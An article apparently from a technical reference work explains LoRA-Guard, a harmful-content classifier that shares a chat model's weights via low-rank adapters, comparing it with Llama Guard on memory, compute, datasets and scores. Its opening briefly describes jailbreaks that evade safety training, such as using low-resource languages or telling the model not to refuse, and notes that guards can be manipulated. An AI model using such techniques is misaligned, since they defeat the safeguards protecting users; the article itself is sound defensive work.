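# LoRA-Guard: a content-safety classifier that shares the chat model's own weights

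## Guard models, low-rank adapters and the measures used to score them

LoRA-Guard detects harmful content in conversations with a chatbot. It reuses the chat model's weights, so a device does not need to hold a second large model. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), all at Samsung R&D Institute UK, proposed it in *LoRA-Guard* with mobile phones in mind. They released the first version of the paper in July 2024 and a second, with different chat models, training data and baselines, in December 2024.

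LoRA-Guard is a guard model, which labels a user's prompt or a chat model's reply as safe or harmful. The chatbot's operator decides what to do with flagged text. Chat models need this check because they learn from scraped web text, which contains offensive language and illegal advice, and can reproduce both. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around this safety training. Some jailbreaks put the request in a language for which little safety data exists, and others instruct the model not to refuse. A guard can still catch the exchange when the chat model complies, although a guard built from a language model can itself be manipulated through its input.

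A guard can read the prompt, the reply, or both together. Checking the prompt lets the operator stop a request before the chat model generates anything. Checking the reply catches harm that the prompt gave no sign of. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. Operators often want both checks. In OpenAI's current developer API, a single call can name a chat model and a separate moderation model, and it returns separate moderation results for the input and the output.

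### Llama Guard and the memory of a phone

LoRA-Guard was designed to add fewer weights than Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by further training Llama 2 7B, a general language model with about seven billion weights, on part of a set of 13,997 prompt-reply pairs that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. Llama Guard is a complete second model that runs beside the chat model.

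Llama Guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model writes its verdict as text, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" before it writes anything can also serve as a numerical score.

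Since Llama Guard's categories are part of its input, an operator can replace them without retraining. To train the model to apply whichever categories it was given, Inan and colleagues took some harmful examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". On a test set from OpenAI, Llama Guard had an AUPRC (explained below; 1 is perfect) of 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples of each. These gains are modest but required no retraining. The published version of LoRA-Guard has a fixed list of categories and needs retraining for a new one.

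Llama Guard has 6.74 billion weights, which fill about 13.5 gigabytes of memory at the common precision of two bytes per weight. A phone that runs a 7-billion-parameter chat model locally would need about twice that much memory to hold both models. Compression to four bits per weight would reduce each model to about 3.4 gigabytes, but the guard would still double the total. Elesedy and colleagues also consider the arrangement wasteful because both models need largely the same ability to understand language, which the device stores twice.

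The separate guard models used as baselines in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) range from a Qwen3Guard variant with 0.6 billion parameters to a ShieldGemma model with 27 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest would take 1.2 gigabytes, so the memory problem is less severe than when a 7-billion-parameter guard was the natural comparison, though even the smallest guard is still a second model.

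### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a general technique for specialising a large model with few resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021) to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it, so that the layer uses

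W + (α/r)AB

in place of W. Here A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than m or n. (Hu and colleagues use the letters the other way round; this is the notation of the LoRA-Guard paper.) The matrix B compresses the input to r numbers and A expands those r numbers back to m. The correction can therefore respond to only r different features of its input, however large W is. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change of this sort, and in their experiments LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

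The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing it by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so their product is zero and the model begins training with its original behaviour.

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. A low-rank adapter for it at rank 32 has 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many. The fraction can be far smaller across a whole model, because adapters can use a lower rank and cover only some of the matrices. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting two kinds of matrix in each layer. The device still needs the original 350 gigabytes to run the model, but all tasks can share that one copy.

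After training, an adapter can be merged into W or kept separate. Merging adds (α/r)AB to W, which gives a single matrix of the original size, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as before. A separate adapter adds a little computation whenever it is active, but the operator can switch it off and use the original W. LoRA-Guard keeps its adapters separate because it needs the same W for both chatting and guarding.

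### Scoring a guard

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure for guards because harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that only 3.4% of randomly sampled production traffic at OpenAI deserved any harm label (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). A guard that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 96.6% on that sample.

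The usual measures focus more on the texts a guard flags. Suppose a guard gives a harm score to each of ten test texts, four of which are harmful. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the texts are harmful, harmful, safe, harmful, safe, safe, harmful, safe, safe, safe. If the threshold flags the top five, the guard catches three harmful texts and wrongly flags two safe ones.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that the guard flags, 2/6 = 0.33. It measures how often the guard interferes with users' harmless conversations.

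All four numbers change with the threshold:

| Texts flagged | Harmful texts among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is commonly computed by moving down the guard's ranking and averaging the precision at each point where recall rises, which happens at each harmful text. In the example this is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. A guard that ranked all four harmful texts first would score 1. Because AUPRC depends only on the ranking, a guard can have a high AUPRC and still perform badly at the threshold its operator has chosen, so the false positive rate has to be read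 alongside it.

A guard that guesses at random gets an average score of π, the share of harmful texts in the test set. Its scores have nothing to do with the content, so the texts it flags at any threshold are a random sample of the test set, and on average a share π of them is harmful. Precision therefore averages π at every level of recall, and the precision-recall curve is a flat line at height π with an area of π under it. In the example, guessing would give about 0.4.

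The share of harmful texts affects real guards as well. For a guard with recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

AUPRC scores from test sets with different shares of harmful text are not directly comparable, because precision depends on that share. The three datasets in the LoRA-Guard experiments differ widely in this respect. For example, a guard that catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has a precision of 0.91 when 57% of texts are harmful, but 0.38 when 7% are. At the 3.4% that OpenAI found in its traffic, its precision would be 0.22, so nearly four in five flags would be mistakes.

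### Three datasets

BeaverTails-30k has 30,207 prompt-reply pairs. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, answer 7,774 prompts several times each. Most of the prompts were written to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. One crowdworker judged each pair against 14 harm categories, among them privacy violation, financial crime and animal abuse. The label applies to the pair, so a pair with a harmful question can count as safe if the reply defuses it. The crowdworkers found 57% of pairs unsafe, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.57. Their judgments are noisy. In a larger edition of the dataset, where several people labelled each pair, the labellers agreed on safe or unsafe about 82% of the time.

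*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to ordinary use. It samples conversations from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and keeps the first prompt and reply of each. The version used in the LoRA-Guard experiments has 10,165 pairs, of which about 7% are toxic and just under 2% are jailbreak attempts. The researchers labelled 5,634 examples themselves and accepted an automatic filter's "non-toxic" label for the rest, after a trial in which the filter missed one toxic example in 48.

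The ToxicChat label describes the user's prompt, so a toxic request is still labelled toxic if the chatbot declines it. This is nearly the opposite of the BeaverTails rule, and it puts a guard trained on whole exchanges at a disadvantage. The source of the training data also matters. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a small classifier trained on ToxicChat's training half reached an F1 of 0.72 on the test half, while the best of six classifiers trained on other toxicity datasets reached 0.52. Testing a model on data from a different source than its training data is called out-of-distribution testing.

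The chance level on ToxicChat depends on the subset used for testing. Guessing scores about 0.07 on the full test half of 5,083 examples. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses only the 2,853 test examples with human labels, of which 362 are harmful, and this raises the chance level to 0.13.

Markov and colleagues released the OpenAI Moderation set, which consists of 1,680 texts without replies. Its eight categories cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for the most severe forms of the first three. The texts come from web pages and language models, though researchers usually call them prompts. *ShieldGemma* (2024) notes that they don't resemble user prompts or chatbot replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 522 of the texts (31%) as unsafe.

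Many texts lack a label in some categories because confidence was too low to assign one. If a text has missing labels and no positive ones, it is unclear whether it is harmful. Elesedy and colleagues count such texts as harmful in the July version of the LoRA-Guard paper but remove them in the December version. Both choices raise the share of harmful texts above 31%.

The chance level under each labelling rule can be estimated from the December version's figures. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a successor of Llama Guard, it gives a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.79 and a false positive rate of 0.17 on this dataset. By the formula above, these figures imply that about 61% of the remaining texts are harmful, and the figures for the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B imply the same share. With 522 harmful texts, that leaves roughly 330 safe ones. Under the July rule, all the other texts would count as harmful,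 or about 80% of the 1,680. The chance level is therefore near 0.6 for the December labels and near 0.8 for the July labels, though these are estimates from rounded numbers. An AUPRC of 0.83 would be barely better than guessing under the July rule, but a strong result if the gaps counted as safe.

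## How LoRA-Guard works and what its design costs

LoRA-Guard stores one model and runs it in two ways. A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its embedding φ turns each token into a list of numbers. The backbone f, a stack of transformer layers, turns these lists into features that represent the text. The output layer h_chat uses the features to score every possible next token. For a text x, the chat model therefore computes

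h_chat(f(φ(x))),

while the guard computes

h_guard(f′(φ(x))).

Here f′ is the same backbone with LoRA adapters attached, and the guard head h_guard is a small linear layer that produces harm scores. Elesedy and colleagues call the chat computation the generative path and the guard computation the guarding path.

Suppose a user asks a phone's chatbot the earlier question about buying a tiger. The app can first run the question through the guarding path, which gives it a low harm score. The app then turns the adapters off, and the chat model writes its reply one token at a time. If the reply suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo, a second check should catch it. For this check, the app turns the adapters back on and runs the question and reply through the backbone as a single text, with the label "user" before the question and "agent" before the reply. The guard head returns all its scores at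 once, and the app can withhold the reply if the "unsafe" score is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

The design guarantees that adding the guard does not change what the chat model writes. Training updates only the adapters and the guard head, so with the adapters off, the chat model has its original weights.

*Self-Guard* (Wang et al., 2023) instead retrains the chat model itself to review its own reply and end it with a tag, "harmful" or "harmless". The method adds no weights, and because the tag continues the reply, it needs no second pass over the text. But retraining a chat model can damage its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues found no loss of general abilities in the models and tasks they tested, whereas LoRA-Guard's guarantee against such loss holds for any chat model. Self-Guard's tag also comes too late to stop the model from answering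 a harmful prompt.

### The training recipe

The December version trains guards for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B chat models. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value the later token receives. Elesedy and colleagues put adapters only on the two matrices that produce queries and keys. The adapters have rank 32 and α is 64, so each layer doubles the product AB before adding it to W.

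The guard head has one output for safe or unsafe and one for each of the 14 BeaverTails harm categories. Training minimises

loss = (loss_unsafe + loss_category) / 2,

where loss_category is the average over the 14 category outputs. The overall verdict thus counts as much as all the categories together, and each category has 1/28 of the total weight. Harmful examples also count for more when they are rare. If a category has nine negative examples for every positive one, each positive example counts nine times. Otherwise the guard could achieve a low loss on a rare category, such as animal abuse, by scoring every text near zero.

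The researchers trained for 30 passes over 24,672 BeaverTails exchanges and kept the checkpoint with the highest AUPRC on 2,514 others. They note that far fewer passes were enough for good results. Every training example contained both a prompt and a reply, so the December guards were not trained on prompts alone, which is the input for the first check in the tiger example.

### Counting the weights

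The parameter overhead of a guard is the number of weights it adds to those the chat model already needs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. In each, the query matrix turns 4096 numbers into 4096, and the key matrix turns 4096 numbers into 1024 (it is smaller because several queries share each key). A rank-32 adapter needs 32 weights for every row and every column of its matrix, which gives

32 × 32 × [(4096 + 4096) + (4096 + 1024)] = 13,631,488

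adapter weights, where the first 32 is the number of layers and the second is the rank. Elesedy and colleagues give the same figure, rounded to 13.6 million, in the July version for rank-32 adapters on Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions. The guard head adds about 61,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the whole guard takes up about 27 megabytes, or 0.17% of the chat model's size.

Llama Guard 3-8B, a separate guard the same size as the chat model, takes about 16 gigabytes. A phone maker could also shrink the separate guard, as Meta did shortly before the December version appeared. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.2 1B, removed four of its 16 layers and narrowed the rest. They stored each weight in four bits and used a larger Llama Guard as a teacher to recover lost accuracy. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible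 tokens to 20, because a guard needs very few words to give its verdict. The resulting model takes 440 megabytes. On a Motorola Razr phone, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second.

The table shows what each guard adds to Llama 3.1 8B, whose own weights take about 16.1 gigabytes at 16 bits.

| Guard | Weights added | Memory added | Total with the chat model |
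|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard | 13.7 million | 27 MB | 16.1 GB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion | 440 MB | 16.5 GB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 19 GB |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 32 GB |

Elesedy and colleagues advertise a "100-1000x" reduction, which refers to the "weights added" column. Llama Guard 3-8B adds about 590 times as many weights as LoRA-Guard adds to a chat model of the same size. Using LoRA-Guard instead only halves the system's total memory, because the phone must hold the chat model in either case. The ratio also doesn't account for how many bits each weight takes. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 has 80 times as many weights as the LoRA-Guard adapters but only 16 times as many bytes, and replacing it with LoRA-Guard would save about 2.5% of total memory.

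The saving is proportionally larger when the chat model is small. A 1-billion-parameter chat model compressed to four bits per weight takes roughly 0.6 gigabytes. A 440-megabyte guard would increase that by about 70%, while LoRA-Guard's adapters for a model of this size take 7 megabytes. This is the strongest case for using LoRA-Guard on a phone, but it assumes that the adapters still work on a compressed backbone. Elesedy and colleagues did all their computing at 16 bits, so they did not test this.

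### The second pass over the text

The parameter overhead also doesn't measure computing time. When a chat model writes a reply, it stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed. This KV cache saves it from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. At the end of the reply, the cache covers nearly the entire exchange, but LoRA-Guard cannot reuse it exactly. The adapters change the keys and the attention pattern in the first layer. This changes the layer's output, which in turn changes the keys and values in every later layer. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activated LoRA* that the text must go through all the layers again, including any without adapters.

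A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Checking a 500-token exchange with an 8-billion-parameter backbone therefore takes

2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 trillion operations.

A separate guard with 1.2 billion weights needs about 1.2 trillion operations for the same text. On a large chat model, LoRA-Guard uses less memory than a small separate guard but does between six and seven times as much arithmetic. On a 1-billion-parameter chat model, the two do about the same amount of arithmetic.

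The second pass takes less time than its operation count suggests. A model generates tokens one after another, and for each one the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model to write 400 tokens, the processor fetches 16 gigabytes of weights 400 times. The guard already has the full text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel and fetch the weights once. In tests reported in Rajput (2026), *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU took 38 milliseconds to read a prompt of about 655 tokens and produce the first token of the answer. The complete answer, of at most 160 tokens, took 2.8 seconds. Reading a text of 8,192 tokens took 489 milliseconds with active adapters and 413 without.

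On such hardware, a guard pass would add only one or two per cent to the time of a reply. The increase would probably be larger on a phone, which has much less computing power, because the guard pass processes text in parallel and so depends on computing power more than generation does. A check on the prompt is also more noticeable than a check on the reply, because it delays the first word.

The second pass can run with little extra memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values of 500 tokens take up about 66 megabytes, more than twice the size of the adapters. A chat model has to keep them to generate the next token. A classifier that returns its scores after one pass doesn't generate tokens, so it can discard each layer's keys and values after finishing that layer, holding only about 2 megabytes of them at a time.

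In the July version, Elesedy and colleagues conclude that LoRA-Guard reduces inference time as well as memory. They report no measurements of inference time in either version, and the claim is missing from the December conclusion. LoRA-Guard could plausibly save some time compared with a Llama Guard of the same size, which has to process a list of categories with every conversation and generate its verdict as text. But LoRA-Guard on an 8-billion-parameter backbone would probably be slower than a 1-billion-parameter guard.

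### Reusing the chat model's cache

Activated LoRA, which Greenewald and colleagues developed at IBM Research, removes most of the second pass. Its adapters take effect only from a short marker placed after the text. In a transformer of this type, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The keys and values before the marker are therefore identical to those the chat model computed, so the adapted model can reuse the chat model's cache.

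Let T_cache be the number of tokens already in the cache and T_new the number of new ones, including the marker. Greenewald and colleagues show that the number of operations before the adapted model's first output grows as

T_cache × T_new for Activated LoRA, and (T_cache + T_new)² for ordinary LoRA.

The extra cache memory grows as T_new for Activated LoRA and as T_cache + T_new for ordinary LoRA. With 500 cached tokens and a five-token marker, the expressions for operations give 2,500 for Activated LoRA and about 255,000 for ordinary LoRA, a hundredfold difference. If the guard checks a prompt first, the chat model can also reuse the guard's cache up to the marker and begin its reply from there, so the check adds little work beyond processing the marker.

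Greenewald and colleagues timed adapters that wrote a 16-token judgement of a chat model's answer, using seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Activated LoRA was two to seven times as fast as ordinary LoRA with 250-token prompts, and up to 35 times as fast with the longest ones. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 58 times on server GPUs, but with prompts of 65,000 tokens. Phone chats are usually much shorter, so the 250-token figures are the better guide.

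The drawback is that the adapters can no longer change how the model processes the conversation, so they have to extract the verdict from features that the chat model computed for a different purpose. Greenewald and colleagues found that Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate. In their experiment closest to LoRA-Guard, they trained a jailbreak detector in both forms at rank 32 and tested it on data from new sources. Ordinary LoRA caught 89.8% of the jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1.1%, and Activated LoRA caught 86.3% with a rate of 1.3%. Activated LoRA therefore missed about a third more jailbreaks (13.7% versus 10.2%), though Greenewald and colleagues describe the difference between the two forms as very small.

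An operator could also give ordinary adapters the chat model's cache and accept the mismatch. Rajput tried this with adapters for arithmetic and for answering questions about documents. With 8,000 tokens of context, the first token came 16 times sooner. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points in one training run and by 0.8 in another. Question-answering scores fell by 6.6 points with 2,000 tokens of context and by 4.5 with 8,000. These are small experiments by a single author, and none tested harm detection, so the loss for a guard could be different. *LRAgent* (2026) keeps more of each adapter's own information by splitting the cache into a base part that all adapters share and a low-rank part, which cut cache memory by nearly a third.

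Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, avoid a separate pass by running the guard while the chat model writes. A processor generating text for one user spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so their system, ToRA, fetches each weight once and uses it for both the next token and the harm score. ToRA's adapters sit in the upper half of the layers, and the guard reads the chat model's cache for earlier tokens. Unlike Rajput's adapters, ToRA's were trained to work with that cache.

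With a 0.6-billion-parameter chat model on a workstation GPU and 2,000 tokens of context, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, while a separate guard of the same size added 86%. ToRA also produces a score at every token, so the app can stop a harmful reply partway through. Most of the speed depends on purpose-built GPU code. With standard code, sharing the cache still had an overhead of 15% to 52%. ToRA shows that a guard can share the chat model's weights without a full second pass, but its design differs from LoRA-Guard's, and its timings do not apply to a phone.

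### Weight access and fixed categories

LoRA-Guard needs access to the chat model's weights and internal features, so a company that uses someone else's model through an online service cannot add it. The company could still send the text to a separate guard. The adapters also work only with the model they were trained on. A phone maker that replaces its chat model has to train a new LoRA-Guard, whereas a separate guard such as Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 could be kept.

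The fixed harm categories are another limit. An operator who wants to add to the 14 categories from BeaverTails, or change what counts as harmful, needs newly labelled examples and another training run. Elesedy and colleagues advise adapting the categories to the application and its audience, since groups and societies differ in what they consider harmful. A phone could store several sets of adapters for different audiences, at 27 megabytes each, but collecting the labels to train them is harder.

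Llama Guard can take new categories through its prompt. Elesedy and colleagues say their framework allows this too. In the July version, they suggest replacing the classifier with a head that generates text, as Llama Guard does, and in the December version they leave the evaluation of such a guard to future work. The change would make the design somewhat less efficient. The guard would have to process the category descriptions along with each conversation, and if it generated a verdict of several tokens, it would have to keep its own KV cache until it finished.

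## What the authors' experiments found

The July and December 2024 versions of the LoRA-Guard paper report separate experiments, so their scores don't measure progress from one version to the next. In the July version, Elesedy and colleagues trained some guards on ToxicChat and others on the OpenAI Moderation set, for the chat models TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the December version, they trained guards for newer Llama models on BeaverTails-30k and used ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set only for testing. Each LoRA-Guard score is the median of three training runs with different random seeds.

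### ToxicChat in the July version

When trained and tested on ToxicChat, LoRA-Guard did about as well as the best existing classifier for that dataset and better than Llama Guard.

| Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, TinyLlama | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
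| ToxicChat-T5-large | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned on ToxicChat | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

ToxicChat-T5-large is a separate classifier with 738 million weights, fine-tuned on the same dataset. Its AUPRC is within the spread of the LoRA-Guard results, where the best and worst of the three Llama 2 runs differ by 0.05. LoRA-Guard's advantage here is that it adds only three to five million weights to the chat model.

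The comparison with Llama Guard is weaker than it looks in the table. Elesedy and colleagues did not run Llama Guard on ToxicChat. They took the 0.63 from a table by Inan and colleagues and read the 0.81 off a graph in the same paper. Those scores appear to be for prompts alone, whereas LoRA-Guard also read the chatbot's reply, which may have helped because a refusal is a good hint that the prompt was toxic. The test data probably differed too, because Inan and colleagues published in December 2023 and LoRA-Guard used the January 2024 edition of ToxicChat. LoRA-Guard's lead of 0.07 to 0.10 over the fine-tuned Llama Guard is encouraging, but some of it may come from these differences.

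The July version gives no false positive rates, but they can be calculated from the precision and recall. About 7% of the test examples are toxic, so a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.90 imply that the Llama 3 guard flagged about 2% of safe examples. For TinyLlama the figure is about 3%.

Rank-8 adapters were enough for this task, and much larger ones did worse. Elesedy and colleagues tried ranks of 8, 32 and 128, each with two batch sizes. The median AUPRC was between 0.83 and 0.91 at ranks 8 and 32, and between 0.64 and 0.84 at rank 128. In one rank-128 setting for Llama 2, the AUPRC of the best and worst runs differed by 0.74, so at least one run had failed almost completely. They used the same learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have improved the results at rank 128.

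### BeaverTails in the December version

The December guards scored higher still on their own dataset, and this time Elesedy and colleagues ran the Llama Guard 3 baselines themselves.

| Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
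| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | – | – | – | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Llama Guard 3 missed about half of the harmful exchanges, but its definition of harm differs from that of BeaverTails. Meta had not trained it on BeaverTails, whose categories include lying, spreading rumours and crude language. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* lists 13 categories based on the MLCommons consortium's industry standard, which mostly covers crimes, dangerous advice and hate. If a chatbot suggests a lie to tell a friend, Llama Guard 3 can correctly label the exchange safe under its own categories and still get the BeaverTails example wrong.

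Training Llama Guard 2, the predecessor of Llama Guard 3, on BeaverTails raised its F1 from 0.736 to 0.852 and its false positive rate from 0.059 to 0.101, according to Meta's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*. Meta also notes in the card that BeaverTails has a lower bar for calling content unsafe. Most of the F1 gap between LoRA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 could therefore come from the training data.

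The fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 is a fairer comparison, and LoRA-Guard roughly matches it. LoRA-Guard's F1 is slightly higher, at 0.86 to 0.88, but so is its false positive rate. These small differences mean little because the two models were tested on different portions of the data. Meta had found that Llama Guard 2's original training set overlapped with the standard test set, so it made its own split. Roughly matching a fully fine-tuned model of eight billion weights with adapters of a few million is still the best result in either version of the paper.

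There is probably little room for improvement on this dataset. The figures in the table imply that LoRA-Guard matched the crowdworkers' labels on 85% to 87% of the test pairs. If the 82% agreement in the larger BeaverTails edition is between pairs of labellers who make mistakes independently, each labeller is right about 90% of the time, and a perfect guard would match only about 90% of the labels. The test may also be easier than new conversations. Each BeaverTails prompt has about four replies, and Elesedy and colleagues do not report whether test prompts also appear in the training data.

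An operator might still prefer Llama Guard 3 for its low false positive rate. If the BeaverTails error rates carried over to traffic that was 3.4% harmful, the share OpenAI found in its own traffic, LoRA-Guard on the 8B model would have a precision of 0.17 and Llama Guard 3-8B would have 0.38. LoRA-Guard would catch far more of the harmful text, but five out of six of its flags would be mistakes. Both would probably do better on real traffic, because most BeaverTails prompts are attempts to provoke a chatbot and even the safe exchanges are harder to judge than ordinary chat.

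Scores for individual harm categories vary much more than scores for the overall verdict. They were only 0.17 to 0.24 for misinformation and 0.27 to 0.32 for terrorism and organised crime, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for animal abuse. Rarity explains some of the gap, because guessing also scores low in a rare category. The terrorism output rarely raised false alarms, with false positive rates of 0.02 to 0.07. An app that only needs to block harmful text can use the overall verdict, but one that handles terrorism differently from other harms could not rely on the category outputs.

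### What the adapters add

A simpler design leaves out the adapters and trains only the guard head on the chat model's unchanged features. Elesedy and colleagues tested this in both versions. In July they also tried a larger head, a small neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows the AUPRC for the 8-billion-parameter chat models, using the best batch size for each head.

| Test | Linear head alone | Larger head alone | Adapters and linear head |
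|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (July) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI Moderation (July) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BeaverTails (December) | 0.93 | – | 0.95 |

The adapters helped a great deal on ToxicChat. The larger head closed less than a quarter of the gap with the adapters, even though it has 5.1 million weights to their 3.4 million. So the improvement does not come simply from training more weights. A head alone, however large, can use only the features that the chat model already computes.

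On BeaverTails, AUPRC rose only slightly, from 0.91–0.93 to 0.94–0.95 across the three chat models. The false positive rate fell more, from 0.30–0.38 to 0.11–0.16. Some of that fall was a trade-off with recall, which dropped from 0.91 to 0.82–0.88. For the 8B model, the adapters halved the false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.15 and lowered recall by three points. AUPRC changed little because more than half of the BeaverTails examples are harmful, so precision stays high even when a guard flags many safe ones.

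The head alone uses the same features as the chat model, so in principle it can classify text as the chat model processes it, without a second pass. These scores don't measure that saving. For an operator who cares more about speed than false alarms, an AUPRC of 0.93 with almost no extra computing could be the better choice.

The adapters made almost no difference on the OpenAI set, but the labels in that set make it hard for any guard to do much better than the others, as explained below.

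Elesedy and colleagues also tested LLM Self Defense, which uses the chat model itself as the classifier. They put each exchange into a prompt asking whether it described harmful behaviour and read the output as a yes or no. This method needs no training or extra weights, but on BeaverTails it failed to separate harmful exchanges from safe ones. Llama 3.2 3B flagged 99% of both. Llama 3.2 1B flagged 72% of harmful exchanges and 78% of safe ones, and Llama 3.1 8B flagged 77% of harmful exchanges and 71% of safe ones. The 1B model gave neither a yes nor a no for 45% of the examples. Elesedy and colleagues counted these as "unsafe", but report that counting them as safe would not have helped much.

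In July, with a differently worded prompt, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both reached an F1 of 0.44 on ToxicChat, while TinyLlama correctly flagged almost nothing. A score of 0.44 is low but well above guessing, so the failure of self-checking in December may be partly due to the prompt wording or the dataset, and two prompts are too few to rule out the method in general.

### Transfer to the OpenAI Moderation set

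The results so far come from guards tested on the kind of data they were trained on, but phone users will send things that are not in any training set. The December version's first test on a different kind of data applied the guards trained on BeaverTails to the OpenAI Moderation set. Elesedy and colleagues describe LoRA-Guard's AUPRC as close to that of Llama Guard 3, with a considerably higher false positive rate. The numbers are worse than this description suggests once the chance level is taken into account.

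The formula for precision given earlier can be rearranged to find the share of harmful texts, π, from a guard's precision P, recall R and false positive rate F:

π = PF / (PF + R(1 − P)).

For LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B, this gives

0.82 × 0.52 / (0.82 × 0.52 + 0.54 × 0.18) = 0.81.

The last column of the table applies the same calculation to every guard.

| Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Implied π |
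|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

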